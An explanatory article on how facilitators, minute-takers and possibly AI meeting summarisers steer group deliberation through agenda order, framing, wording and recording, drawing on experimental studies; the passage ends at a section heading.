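# How human facilitators steer group deliberation, and whether AI summarisers of design discussions do the same

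## How a group's talk becomes a recorded decision

A deliberative forum is an organised meeting in which members of the public discuss a question in order to advise on it or decide it. Examples include citizens' juries, citizens' assemblies and neighbourhood planning workshops. Public authorities have used such forums increasingly since the early 1990s, as Barisione (2012) notes in *Framing a Deliberation*. They usually let the forums advise but not make binding decisions, so someone else decides, often based only on the written result.

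A facilitator (some organisations say moderator) runs the discussion by opening topics, giving turns, restating points and looking for agreement. A minute-taker writes the record that represents the discussion afterwards. In a small meeting one person may do both jobs. Either job leaves room for influence, because somebody has to choose which parts of two hours of talk go into a page or two. AI summarisers, which are language models that turn a group's talk or comments into a shorter text, now do part of this work.

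### Five steps in the planning of a park

In *Why that not now*, Mondada, Svensson and van Schepen (2015) studied video recordings of residents helping to plan a park on an old military site in a French city. About 25 residents came to each meeting. A few city officers sat at the edge of the room and mostly listened. The residents talked in small groups, then a facilitator took their proposals one at a time.

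The process starts with the question, which the public authority and the organisers usually set before any resident arrives. Here the city had already decided on a park and asked for ideas about it. In *Framing the Remit*, a note for the Australian newDemocracy Foundation, Carson warns organisers not to lead participants toward a predetermined answer, or appear to do so. The authority can also choose who runs the forum. In Ireland the prime minister appoints the chair and secretary of each national citizens' assembly (Saintraint 2026, *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*), although an OECD guideline calls for a co-ordinating team at arm's length from the commissioning authority. Irish civil servants told Saintraint and a colleague that they already run core public institutions and can be trusted to run the assemblies too.

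Next, the options to discuss are chosen, partly by organisers in advance, through the briefing material and the timetable, and partly by the facilitator in the room. When a resident named Géomard proposed shared gardens, the facilitator, Prévost, asked what the objective behind them was, called them "already a precise response" and postponed them to the next session, two weeks later. Prévost called a sports area in the old moats "a bit early" and gave the same answer to a proposal for an athletics track. General wishes belonged to the first session and concrete ideas to the second, but nobody had publicly announced this rule, and residents learned it when their proposals were postponed. Prévost glanced at a city officer while postponing some of these ideas, and Mondada and colleagues take the glances as a sign that the timetable was partly the city's.

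The facilitator also controls who speaks, though residents can raise a hand or talk over everyone, as several did when someone at one table brought up a swimming pool. Giving someone a turn can shape what they say. Just before calling on Géomard, Prévost told the room that it was now discussing "intentions" and "uses". Géomard then presented the gardens as a matter of uses, borrowing a heading from the whiteboard, and insisted that they were not a detail.

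Then someone has to word the proposal. In this forum, the facilitator restated what the resident had said and offered that version to the group. Conversation analysts call this a formulation, a version of someone's words offered as their gist or consequence. A resident named Blondin suggested an ecological spirit for the park, with small allotment gardens where children could discover plants. Prévost asked for "simply the spirit" and said they would see about the allotments. Blondin went along with this. The speaker and the group share control of this step only if they are quick and confident enough to correct whoever is wording the proposal.

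The last step is writing the proposal down, which Prévost did on a whiteboard, normally after the group had agreed. *Embodied trajectories of writing of collective proposals in grassroots democracy meetings*, a study of video recordings of participatory meetings, found that the facilitator went straight and briskly to the board when agreement was clear. But Prévost also offered to write down "shared gardens" as a concession while refusing to discuss them, and another resident, whose sports proposal had just met the same refusal, asked for the word "sport" to go somewhere on the board. A planner who later read only the board would have trouble telling an idea that 25 people had endorsed from one that the facilitator had written down but refused to discuss.

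### What facilitators and minute-takers are meant to do

Facilitators are trained to aim for impartiality. The National Issues Forums Institute, a nonpartisan American non-profit, teaches moderators to avoid agreeing or disagreeing with participants and to avoid using personal experience to make a point. Its *Introduction to Moderating for Deliberation* (2025) also tells them to encourage differing points of view and ask for viewpoints held by people outside the group. *Effective Facilitation for Deliberation* (Carcasson, 2014), a training workbook from Colorado State University, includes advice on specific phrases. It says facilitators may praise a good question but should be careful with "good point!", which rewards an opinion. They should also avoid leading questions, which suggest the answer the questioner wants. When they paraphrase, they should invite correction with a question such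 as "is that right?", since they may have missed the point or caught only part of it, and the speaker may feel awkward about objecting.

This impartiality applies to the subject, not the process. Carcasson explicitly says that facilitators should care about the process and intervene in it. Because the facilitator is not a member of the group, Carcasson counts anything the facilitator does as an intervention, including asking a question or paraphrasing. Some of the recommended interventions are quite strong. For example, when a group is one-sided, a facilitator may play devil's advocate and raise views that nobody present holds. A facilitator who is perfectly impartial about the subject can therefore change what a group concludes, and by Carcasson's account sometimes should.

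Concealing their opinions does not fully prevent moderators from steering a group. NAAEE's *Tips for Moderators* (2022) says participants should leave without knowing the moderator's views, but warns that moderators are often unaware of how much power they have to shape the group. Prévost gave no opinion on shared gardens in that exchange, but still decided that the group would not discuss them that day.

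Minute-takers work to a similar ideal. ICSA's *Minute taking* (2017), a British guide for company boards, asks for an accurate, impartial and balanced record. The Government of Canada tells minute-takers to keep out judgments and personal opinions and to stick to the essentials. But picking out the essentials is itself a judgment. ICSA more or less concedes this by listing the ability to identify which parts of a discussion are material as a key skill of the job.

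Guides for public meetings differ on how closely notes should follow participants' wording. REL Northwest's *Tips and Tools for Taking Notes during Community Engagement Sessions* (2026) tells note-takers to keep participants' own words wherever possible and to review the notes within 24 hours. National Issues Forums Institute's *Democracy's Challenge* tells the recorder to express the main ideas in brief, clear phrases, and to capture tensions and trade-offs as well as common ground. Both instructions are sensible, but a brief phrase is seldom what the resident actually said. ICSA makes a board's chairman and other members responsible for confirming that the minutes are accurate, but residents who attend a single evening may never see the record.

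### How a language model comes to summarise a meeting

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words "Mary had a little", an example from CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, it calculates what is most likely to come next and produces "lamb". It adds that word to the text, predicts again, and in this way writes whole pages. It learns to do this in pre-training, when developers run it through an enormous quantity of text and adjust its internal numbers to improve its predictions. A later stage, post-training, shapes which of the many possible answers the model tends to give. OpenAI describes the aim of this stage as aligning the model to human values and preferences, and its *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists human trainers among the sources of the information the company uses.

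To summarise a meeting, software first transcribes the recording. It then gives the model the transcript and an instruction, for example to write minutes under certain headings, and the model produces the text that its training makes likely after such a request. Nobody has to write a rule for which residents' remarks count, because the selection depends on the training, the instruction and the transcript. The transcript leaves out non-verbal cues, such as Prévost's glances at the city officer. *AutoMeet* (2025), a study of automated meetings in car engineering, lists such cues, along with overlapping speech and drifting topics, among the things that make meetings hard to summarise.

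British councils have used Minute, a tool of this kind built by the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. *It only takes a minute* (Rumens, 2025) describes how its template for planning committees works. The tool drafts a transcript that identifies who spoke and when, predicts where each agenda item begins, and drafts minutes for each item. A council officer then corrects the draft, by hand or with more help from the AI, and creates the final record. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* reports that in early tests in central government, the tool saved an hour of work on the minutes of a one-hour meeting. Checking the draft against the full recording would take up much of the time saved.

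The people who write the template also influence the record, because they choose the headings it must follow. More than 400 people in 22 councils tested Minute, and the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government* reports that some of them used the planning template for other long or complicated meetings. In September 2026, DSIT's *Transcribe meetings and generate draft minutes using AI* announced default templates while the department was expanding access to the tool across government.

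An AI summariser can also work live, and *AutoMeet* points out that the convener then has no chance to revise the summary first. If the group sees that summary on a screen, the model is doing a facilitator's job as well as taking minutes, because it is restating people's points to them while they are still making up their minds.

### Agenda effects, framing effects and open persuasion

An agenda effect is a change in a group's decision caused by which options it considers, or in what order. Suppose the residents had reached the postponed gardens in the last ten minutes of the second session and rejected them because sports grounds already filled the available land. The order of discussion would have caused the rejection, since the gardens were as good an idea as before.

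A framing effect is a change in people's responses that comes from how someone describes a question or option. A facilitator could present the gardens as places where neighbours grow food together, or as parts of the park reserved for plot-holders. Both descriptions could be true of the same gardens, but they might well win different levels of support. Barisione argues that frames usually work implicitly, by defining the issue and the alternatives, and that they can structure a discussion even when the organisers have supplied arguments on several sides.

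Open persuasion gives people a reason and lets them see who is giving it. When Géomard said that the gardens would be good for conviviality, and a neighbour added that they would be educational too, anyone in the room could have answered. Residents cannot object to the order of topics if they do not know it was a choice, or to the rewording of a proposal if they do not know it was reworded. A facilitator who paraphrases a speaker and then sincerely asks "is that right?" is a borderline case, because the question lets at least the speaker see the framing and challenge it.

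### Measuring steering

Steering is a change in a group's recorded result that comes from who or what facilitated or summarised, whether or not anyone intended it. It is always a comparison. Write Y(A) for the result that a group would record under facilitator A, and Y(B) for the result that the same group would record under B. Then

steering by A, relative to B = Y(A) − Y(B)

where B may be another person, a program, or no facilitator at all. The result has to be something that a researcher can count or score, such as the share of the land that goes to gardens, or whether gardens appear in the minutes.

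The recordings of the French meetings cannot supply this number. They show how Prévost handled the gardens, but not what the residents would have recorded with another facilitator. No recording could show that, because a group that repeated a meeting would remember the first one. Von Schneidemesser, Stasiak and Oppold, in *Matching Facilitation Methods to Deliberative Purposes*, think it plausible that the same people would reach entirely different recommendations with a psychologist in charge than with a sociologist. Researchers have to compare different groups instead, as these three did when they tried three facilitation designs on the same problem. Participants in the Dynamic Facilitation design reported a much wider range of views in their group than participants in the other two did. The method may have drawn out differences that stayed hidden elsewhere, or helped people notice them,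 but its participants may also have disagreed more to begin with.

Random assignment deals with that second possibility. Suppose a lottery sends 20 groups of residents to facilitator A and 20 to facilitator B. Keen gardeners, loud talkers and old enemies are equally likely to end up with either facilitator, and these differences tend to cancel out over many groups. If A's groups give 30% of the land to gardens on average and B's give 22%, the estimate of steering is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error that depends on the number of groups and how much they vary. The number of groups matters most, because 25 people who have spent an evening listening to each other are not 25 independent observations. Without a lottery, the comparison can mislead badly. For example, if a city sends its most experienced facilitators to its angriest neighbourhoods, experienced facilitators will seem to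 cause conflict.

The record is easier to study than the other steps because a minute-taker and a language model can work from the same recording once the talk is over. Any difference between their texts then cannot come from the residents. Researchers still need repeated trials, because either the person or the model may summarise the same recording differently a second time. Live summaries are harder to compare because they can alter the talk that follows.

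A difference measured this way does not show the facilitator's motive, or that the result got worse. Prévost may only have been keeping to the city's plan for two sessions. Training manuals tell facilitators to draw out residents who have not yet spoken, and doing so will sometimes change the outcome. In the comparison by von Schneidemesser and colleagues, the group without a facilitator produced the most output and was the least satisfied with it. Whether that is better or worse depends on what the forum was for, and judging it requires a separate standard, such as whether the residents recognise the written result as their own.

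Randomised studies of human facilitators give us a baseline for assessing new AI systems that extract a group's shared intention from a design discussion. The question is at which of the five steps an AI summariser does what researchers have shown people to do. A tool like Minute mainly affects the record. A model that restates proposals during the meeting also affects their wording, and one that chooses the next topic or speaker has taken over most of what Prévost did in that room.

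## Choosing the question, the options and their order

Three residents have to agree on one use for a corner of a park: a playground, a garden or a sports court. They rank the options like this:

- Ana: playground, garden, sports court
- Ben: garden, sports court, playground
- Chloé: sports court, playground, garden

The playground beats the garden by two votes to one, since Ana and Chloé prefer it. The garden beats the sports court with the votes of Ana and Ben. But the sports court beats the playground with the votes of Ben and Chloé. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority has no consistent ranking even though each resident does.

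Suppose the facilitator holds a vote between two of the options, then a second vote between the winner and the third option. If the first vote is between the playground and the garden, the playground wins and then loses to the sports court. If it is between the garden and the sports court, the garden wins and then loses to the playground. If it is between the sports court and the playground, the sports court wins and then loses to the garden. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result, even if they give no opinion and count every vote correctly.

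Residents who know the order in advance can resist to some extent. Suppose the sports court, Ana's least favourite option, comes last. Ana can see that it will win if the playground wins the first round, so she does better to vote for the garden, which then beats the sports court. But a facilitator who expects this can still make any of the three options win in this example by choosing the right order. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, describes a large theoretical literature on the difference between sincere and strategic voting. If everyone votes sincerely, meaning for the option they prefer in each round, the person setting the agenda has almost dictatorial power. Strategic voting like Ana's reduces that power considerably. The article adds that this result assumes one particular type of agenda, and that the agenda setter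 has more influence under other types that real committees use.

A cycle of this kind occurs only when people disagree in a particular pattern. If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings would produce a cycle, or about 6%. The chance rises with more people and more options, but real people do not rank at random.

### Options that vary by degree

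Many design questions are about amounts, such as how much land goes to gardens and how much to sport. For these questions, theory gives the agenda setter far more room to steer the result. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) considers options that differ along two or more dimensions, and voters who always prefer the option closest to their ideal. It shows that a chain of majority votes can lead from any option to any other, unless some option can survive a vote against every other, which almost never happens. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extends the result to much more general preferences.

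For example, Ana, Ben and Chloé are discussing how much garden and sports ground a large park should have. Ana's ideal is 4 hectares of garden and 4 of sports ground, Ben's is 8 and 4, and Chloé's is 6 and 8. The current plan has 6 hectares of garden and 5 of sports ground, and the facilitator proposes three changes in turn.

| Current plan (garden, sport) | New proposal | Who prefers the new proposal |
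|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 6, 4 | Ana and Ben |
| 6, 4 | 8, 5 | Ben and Chloé |
| 8, 5 | 3, 7 | Ana and Chloé |

Each change wins by two votes to one. But the final plan is further from each resident's ideal than the plan they started with, so in a vote between the two, all three would choose the original.

This would be hard to do to a real group. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists what the agenda setter needs, much of which McKelvey had already recognised. The setter has to know everyone's preferences and be free to add as many proposals as necessary. Voters have to support a proposal even when they only barely prefer it to the current one. Many committees also vote on the status quo last, so the setter can only win with something that a majority prefers to the status quo.

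Feld and colleagues also show that it is much easier to move a group towards the centre of its members' wishes than away from it. They measure this with the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. A median line is any line across the map of options with no more than half of the voters' ideals on either side. If the yolk is a single point, that point beats everything else and the setter has no cycle to exploit. If the yolk is small, reaching an extreme outcome takes a long series of proposals or large jumps between them, which a group would probably notice. The three residents above want quite different things, so their yolk is fairly large and three votes were enough.

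### The flying club

In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, Plott and Levine (1978) describe trying to use this power on a large flying club they belonged to, which was about to choose the number and types of aircraft in its fleet. Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those, and the club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and could shape the agenda. They broke the choice into a series of questions, each of which divided the remaining fleets into groups, and the club ended up with the fleet Plott and Levine wanted.

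One meeting cannot show what the club would have chosen under another agenda, so Plott and Levine also ran committees in the laboratory, paying members according to which option won. They found that the agenda could change the decision there too. They concluded that "within a range of circumstances", controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control the decision, but they did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly why the method worked. The payments also fixed what each member wanted, whereas people planning a park may change their minds as they talk.

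Fischbacher and Schudy, in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, let chairs in laboratory committees decide the order of a known series of yes-or-no proposals. The chairs ordered the votes in their own favour, and the other members did little to punish them, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did. Early proposals had the advantage because members traded votes to pass them. The best position therefore depends on the voting procedure and isn't always last. A facilitator who understands the procedure better than the residents do has an advantage over them.

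### The question and its frame

Most forums do not decide through a series of votes, so a facilitator may have no votes to schedule, but the question put to the group still limits the answers. In the French meetings, a resident could have proposed housing on the site, but this would not have answered the question, which the remit had limited to a park before the facilitator spoke.

Organisers don't always notice that they are making this kind of choice. *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, which draws on a practitioner's experience of helping to plan and run a climate forum, describes decisions about framing as "some of them more conscious than others". These decisions affect which viewpoints the procedure admits and which alternatives participants get to consider. In *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation*, a guide for practitioners, Barnes (2026) recommends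 designing guiding questions for each phase of the work, since dialogue, deliberation and joint decision-making have different purposes. A question like "What matters to you about this site?" could open a dialogue, but would be a poor way to choose between two plans.

Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested whether discussion can undo the effect of a frame. Participants read articles about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the influence of special interests, and the version they read affected their opinions. Some participants then discussed the issue in groups. Discussion did not reduce the framing effect when everyone in the group had read the same version, but the effect disappeared when the group included readers of both.

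This is only partly good news for deliberative forums. A forum usually gives everyone the same remit and briefing, so in this respect it resembles the groups whose conversations did not help. Members do bring their own frames from outside, and the site's neighbours may well have argued about housing for years. But a facilitator can rule those arguments out of scope.

Barisione proposes that organisers supply counterframes as well as counterarguments, and that participants be able to reframe the issue during the discussion. This remedy fits this experiment. "A garden costs too much" is a counterargument to a proposal for a garden, while "this is a question about housing" is a counterframe. A briefing could list ten arguments for and against each layout of the park without ever mentioning housing. Calvert and Warren (2014), in *Deliberative Democracy and Framing Effects*, likewise treat framing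 as a problem that organisers might overcome through the forum's design.

### How the Geneva moderators opened the discussion

A facilitator can also change the result without changing the question or the options. In *Small Differences that Matter*, Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville (2014) brought together 122 students in Geneva to discuss whether foreigners who had lived legally in the canton for at least eight years should be able to vote and stand for office. About 44% of the students were foreign citizens. The researchers randomly assigned all the students to three procedures, with four groups of nine to eleven people in each. The moderators all had the same training and only managed requests to speak, so the procedures differed only in what the moderator asked people to do.

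In some groups, the moderator asked everyone to begin by taking a position and justifying it. In others, people discussed relevant values, principles and facts, and took a position after about 40 minutes. In the remaining groups, participants only introduced themselves at the start and held back their positions. Each discussion lasted about 75 minutes. The students rated their support for foreigners' political rights from 0 to 10 before and after the discussion. The average rating beforehand was 6.3.

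| Opening instruction | Average shift in support | Average size of change, in either direction | Clear gain in factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a position and justify it | +0.02 | 1.03 | Yes |
| Discuss values and facts first | +0.07 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Introduce yourself only | −1.37 | 1.83 | No |

Only the last of the three shifts in support was statistically distinguishable from zero. Opening with a request for introductions rather than positions lowered average support by about 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. That is a large effect for one sentence, given that the moderator then did little more than call on people.

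The groups that opened with introductions also had the weakest discussions. Explicit arguments for extending political rights made up 2% of their contributions, against 13% in the groups that started with positions. Empty contributions, which offered no proposal, relevant fact, question or new way of looking at the issue, were about twice as common (16% against 7%). People's opinions also moved towards those the rest of their group had held before the discussion. Baccaro and colleagues suspect pressure to conform, because opinion changes driven by better arguments should not depend so heavily on who is in the group.

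The same pattern makes the main result less reliable. The model predicts that people in the introductions-only groups would have become more favourable, not less, if the other members' typical opinion had started above about 7.7. With only four groups per procedure, different students could have produced a smaller drop or even a rise. The study is better evidence that the opening instruction affects how much people follow their group than that it pushes opinion in a particular direction. It also measured private opinions, which may differ from what a group writes down.

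The instruction that came with the most opinion change also came with the least learning. In a design meeting, a facilitator who reasonably asks residents to keep an open mind and not commit themselves yet might still end up with a group that simply follows its majority.

### Can discussion remove the cycles?

Some political theorists argue that good discussion takes away much of the agenda setter's power. People can still disagree about which option is best, as long as they see the options as lying along the same line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. These preferences are called single-peaked, and they rule out majority cycles.

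Ana, Ben and Chloé might start discussing noise and come to see the options as a line from the quiet garden, through the playground, to the sports court. Ana's and Chloé's rankings already fit this line. Ben's does not, because he likes the garden best but prefers the court to the playground. If he swaps his second and third choices, the playground beats both rivals and wins whatever order of voting the facilitator chooses.

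But suppose the discussion is about age groups instead, and the residents picture the options on a line from the playground for small children, through the sports court for teenagers, to the garden for older people. Now Ana's ranking is the one that does not fit. If she swaps her second and third choices, the sports court beats both rivals. So in this example, a facilitator who can no longer pick the winner through the order of votes could still do so by suggesting what the choice is about.

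*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) looked for this ordering effect in nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of people spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups with trained moderators and putting questions to experts. Participants ranked the options before and after the event, and the rankings covered 13 issues in all. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most participants and calculated the share whose rankings were single-peaked along it.

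That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, came on a little-discussed question about sharing property-tax revenue among towns around New Haven, Connecticut. People who knew more at the end of the weekend showed larger increases than people who knew less. Participants ended with a more shared understanding of what they were disagreeing about. The increase did not come from converging on the same favourite, since agreement about first choices fell on nine of the 13 issues.

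The effect is real, but there are two reasons to doubt how much it protects a group from steering. It was absent on the three issues that had already received wide public attention, where the share fell very slightly on average. A bitter local argument about a park may be closer to those three than to an obscure question about tax revenue. More importantly, on all 13 issues one option could beat or tie with every other option before anyone had deliberated, so there was no cycle at the top for discussion to remove. That suggests cases like the worked example at the start of this section are uncommon in practice, which limits the power of vote order whether or not people deliberate.

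The theory about cycles also takes the list of options as given. In the British Deliberative Poll on the monarchy, participants ranked three possible changes, but the list did not include keeping the monarchy as it was. A more ordinary royal family beat the two republican options both before and after deliberation, but the rankings don't show whether it would have beaten no change.

Australia's 1999 referendum offered voters only two options, keeping the Queen or having a president appointed by parliament, and they kept the Queen. At their first interview, participants in the Australian poll had preferred a third option, a republic with a directly elected president, to either of these. That option could not have won the referendum however single-peaked voters' preferences were, because it was not on the ballot. But after deliberating, the participants switched to the parliamentary model,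 so it is not obvious that leaving out direct election went against what a better-informed public would have wanted.

The line that people see can also shift. The winning option changed in eight of the 13 cases, and the best-fitting line also changed in eight, though not all the same ones. These figures show that a weekend of discussion can change both which option wins and how people see the choice. They don't show that anyone caused the shifts deliberately, and the Deliberative Poll moderators were trained not to steer people towards any option. *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* (Ottonelli and Porello, 2012) examines the idea of agreeing about what is at issue without agreeing on the answer, and its title suggests some doubt about how clear that idea is.

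### Grouping comments under topics

An AI summariser that sorts a group's comments under topics and lists the options sets an agenda. Suppose 24 residents each write down one idea for a site. Ten want a sports court, five want allotments, five want herb beds and four want an orchard. If the summary lists these as four options, the sports court comes first, with twice the support of any other option. If it groups the last three as "gardens", gardens lead by 14 to ten. Both summaries are accurate, but they will give a council officer different ideas of what residents want.

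Neither listing orchards and allotments separately nor grouping them as "gardens" is neutral. If residents who want an orchard would also be happy with allotments, separate entries make that shared support hard to see. If they dislike allotments because of the fences, the heading "gardens" suggests an agreement that does not exist. The model would need information about people's second choices to distinguish these cases, and comments often don't include it.

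Headings also influence what people think the choice is about. A summariser could put the children's allotments that Blondin proposed for the French park under ecology, children's activities or gardens. The allotments would compete with the playground under children's activities and with the orchard under gardens. This is similar to how Plott and Levine divided up the possible fleets, and to what happened when Ana, Ben and Chloé moved from noise to age groups. If residents then decide topic by topic, they may also face the discursive dilemma, in which majority views on separate points contradict the majority view on the whole.

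Experiments with people support the claims that the order of votes, the frame of an article and the opening instruction can each make a difference, but none of the experiments in this section involved a language model. The theory implies that an AI summariser steers a group through its headings and its list of options. This seems likely, but these studies did not measure it. McKelvey's result applies least well, because it needs a series of majority votes, which most design discussions don't have. It would become more relevant if a system repeatedly revised a draft plan and put each change to the group for approval. Such a system might also have much better information about the members' preferences than a human chair does, because it would have processed everything they wrote.

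The order in which a summary lists the options raises a separate problem. Readers might give more weight to the first item, but the flying club and the laboratory committees say nothing about that, because their members were voting through a sequence and not reading down a page. (A model can also have a position bias of its own towards what comes early or late in a transcript.)

An experiment on headings would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could have a model sort a set of residents' comments in two defensible ways, then randomly assign new groups to work from one of the two versions. If the groups that saw "gardens" as a single heading gave more land to gardens than the groups that saw three separate proposals, the difference would show how much the grouping had steered them. A third set of groups should read the unsorted comments, since people may make up their own headings.

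## How much the person leading the discussion changes the result

In 2004 the UN Development Programme organised a national forum in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island country off the west coast of Africa that expected oil revenue. About 3,500 people met in 148 groups to discuss the country's economic priorities, and each group answered twelve questions. A leader ran each group's discussion and recorded its answers. A lottery assigned leaders to groups, so Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (2006), could compare what similar groups recorded under different leaders, which was not possible for the French park.

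The leaders were public officials and people from civil society, and some of them led more than one group. Groups with the same leader were more alike than other groups, which indicates that the leader made a difference. When the questions are ranked by the size of this effect, the leader's identity explained about a fifth of the variance in the groups' answers on the median question. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, summarise the same study but give a higher figure, over a third of the variation in outcomes.

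### What the share of variance measures

Variance measures how spread out a set of results is. The leaders' share is the part of that variance that comes from differences between one leader's groups and another's, rather than between groups with the same leader. Even with a share of one fifth, leaders may have decided far more than a fifth of the answers.

Suppose each group must choose between a garden and a sports court. Half the leaders want the garden and half want the court, and groups left to themselves would also split evenly. The leader decides the result in 40% of groups and has no effect in the other 60%. Groups whose leaders want the garden will then choose it 70% of the time, which is the 40% their leaders decide plus half of the remaining 60%. Groups whose leaders want the court will choose the garden 30% of the time.

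The variance of a yes-or-no result that splits evenly is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The yes rate under each kind of leader is 20 percentage points from the average, so the variance between leaders is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Leaders therefore account for 0.04 / 0.25, or 16%, of the variance, although they decided 40% of the results.

More generally, let p be the proportion of groups in which the leader decides, q the proportion of leaders who want the garden, and g the proportion of groups that would choose it without any influence. The garden then wins in a proportion m = pq + (1 − p)g of all groups, and

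leaders' share = p²q(1 − q) / [m(1 − m)]

The results are a mixture of those the leaders decided and those they did not. A mixture is always at least as varied as the weighted average of its parts, so m(1 − m) cannot be smaller than pq(1 − q). The leaders' share therefore cannot be larger than p, which is why Humphreys and colleagues treat the share as a lower bound on how often leaders get their way. In the garden example the share is p², so a share of one fifth would mean that leaders had decided about 45% of the answers.

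A leader can get their way without changing the result. In the example, half of the groups whose leader decided would have made the same choice anyway, so the leaders changed only 20% of the results. The method also can't detect a bias that all the leaders share, because their groups would all lean the same way.

### What the leaders wanted and what the groups said

The groups' answers tended to match their leaders' own views, and the leaders had more influence on questions where people were unsure what they thought. This suggests that the differences between leaders were not only due to incidental causes, such as one of them explaining a question badly.

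The evidence for the effect of leaders' views is weaker than the evidence that leaders differed. The researchers recorded those views a week after the discussions, so a leader might have adopted the group's opinion. Spada and Vreeland think this unlikely, because the leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. But Imai and Yamamoto (2010), in *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, show that ignoring the problem could considerably exaggerate the effect. Their criticism does not affect the share of variance, which depends only on who led which group.

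Leaders also recorded how much consensus their group had reached, and the leader's identity had its largest effect here, explaining about two thirds of the variance. This is probably because leaders had different ideas of what counts as agreement, though some may have been better at bringing people together. For example, one leader might take three silent people as consenting, while another might take them as unconvinced. Either way, an official who read that a group had reached a broad consensus was learning more about the leader than about the group. An AI summariser that has to state how far residents agreed is doing the task on which these leaders differed most.

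### Four ways to change an answer

Humphreys and colleagues consider four ways a leader could change the recorded result of a discussion. The leader could falsely report what the group decided. People could hold back views they expected the leader to dislike. The leader could persuade them, or could give them information that changed their minds without pressing for a particular answer. These mechanisms differ in their effects beyond the record.

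| Mechanism | What the group says aloud | What members privately think |
|---|---|---|
| False reporting | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Self-censorship | Changed | Unchanged |
| Persuasion | Changed | Changed |
| Information | Changed | Changed |

Private opinions in São Tomé hardly moved, which counts against persuasion and information as the main explanation. False reporting is also a doubtful explanation, because leaders read their entry back to the group before marking it. A leader who invented an answer would have had to read it aloud to the people who had supposedly given it.

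By elimination, self-censorship looks most likely. But reading an answer back is not a perfect safeguard. Training manuals for facilitators warn that people may not want to contradict someone who has just summed them up. A group that is unsure may also accept any reasonable answer, so a leader could pick whichever of two half-formed answers they prefer and read it out in good faith. Rewording a proposal can have the same effect. False reporting and self-censorship are therefore harder to separate than they appear in the table.

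If the effect came mainly from these two mechanisms, surveying participants afterwards would miss most of it, because the record would have changed but their opinions would not.

### When the moderator takes sides

Unlike the researchers in São Tomé, Spada and Vreeland controlled what the discussion leaders said. They ran their experiment in a politics course at Yale University in 2007, where 107 students chose their own coursework by majority vote. The students first chose between three short papers and a short paper plus a long one, then between a single exam on the whole course and a midterm plus a final on the later lectures. The votes were binding on the class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

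Students discussed each question for 15 minutes in 24 groups, mostly of four or five, and then voted by secret ballot. A graduate student moderated each group. At random, moderators either read out neutral remarks or made three short statements in favour of one option, at the beginning, middle and end. Moderators who took a side could also nod or shake their heads while students spoke, but could do nothing else to influence them. These moderators told the researchers that they felt paralysed by the script.

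| What the moderator did | Votes for three short papers | Votes for a midterm and a final |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed neutral | 34 of 41 (83%) | 46 of 49 (94%) |
| Argued for this option | 33 of 34 (97%) | 30 of 31 (97%) |
| Argued against it | 20 of 32 (63%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |

When the discussion leader used three scripted statements and some nodding to argue against the more popular option, support for it fell by about 20 percentage points in both discussions. Arguing for the popular option seems to have had less effect, raising support by 14 points in one discussion and 3 in the other. But only 17% and 6% of students were left to win over, so the experiment cannot show whether it is easier to push a group towards its majority view or away from it.

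The numbers are also small. Twenty points among 32 students is six or seven people, and the 95% confidence interval for the shift towards the long paper runs from just above zero to 41 points. The interval is probably too narrow, because the analysis treats students who had just talked to each other as independent. Spada and Vreeland argue that no correction is needed because they formed the groups at random, but random assignment only deals with differences that existed before the discussion.

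As Spada and Vreeland acknowledge, the experiment also cannot separate the effect of the moderators' argument from the effect of an endorsement by the person in charge. Moderators who favoured the long paper told students that coming up with ideas was the hardest part, and that they could use the short paper as a draft for the long one. This is a decent reason to change one's vote, whoever gives it. Separating the two effects would require some groups to hear the same argument from another student.

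A rule about taking turns shifted votes almost as much as the moderator's advocacy did. In some groups, also chosen at random, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak. In the discussion about papers, this rule shifted votes by about 17 points towards the less popular option, after allowing for what the moderator said. It had no clear effect in the discussion about exams, where hardly anyone held the minority view at the start. If the result for papers is right, a facilitator can shift a vote considerably while doing exactly what the manuals recommend.

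Real moderators can go much further than the script. Spada spent several weeks at meetings of the Participatory Budgeting Council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends money. Moderators there interrupted people, shouted, and warned that anyone who criticised the city government would get no funding for their projects.

It is sometimes acceptable for a discussion leader to take sides. In *Leaders in Social Movements*, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned union leaders to group discussions among workers in Myanmar before a national minimum wage negotiation. The leaders built consensus around their union's preferred policy. That is a union leader's job, since a union has to settle on a demand before it can bargain. Workers also generally know which side the leaders are on. In a citizens' forum the same effect would be a failure, because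 the organisers have told participants that the facilitator is neutral, which gives them less reason to be on their guard. Spada and Vreeland recommend warning participants that moderators can influence them, since research on persuasion has found that people resist more when they know someone may be trying to persuade them.

### Officials and outsiders in Kampala

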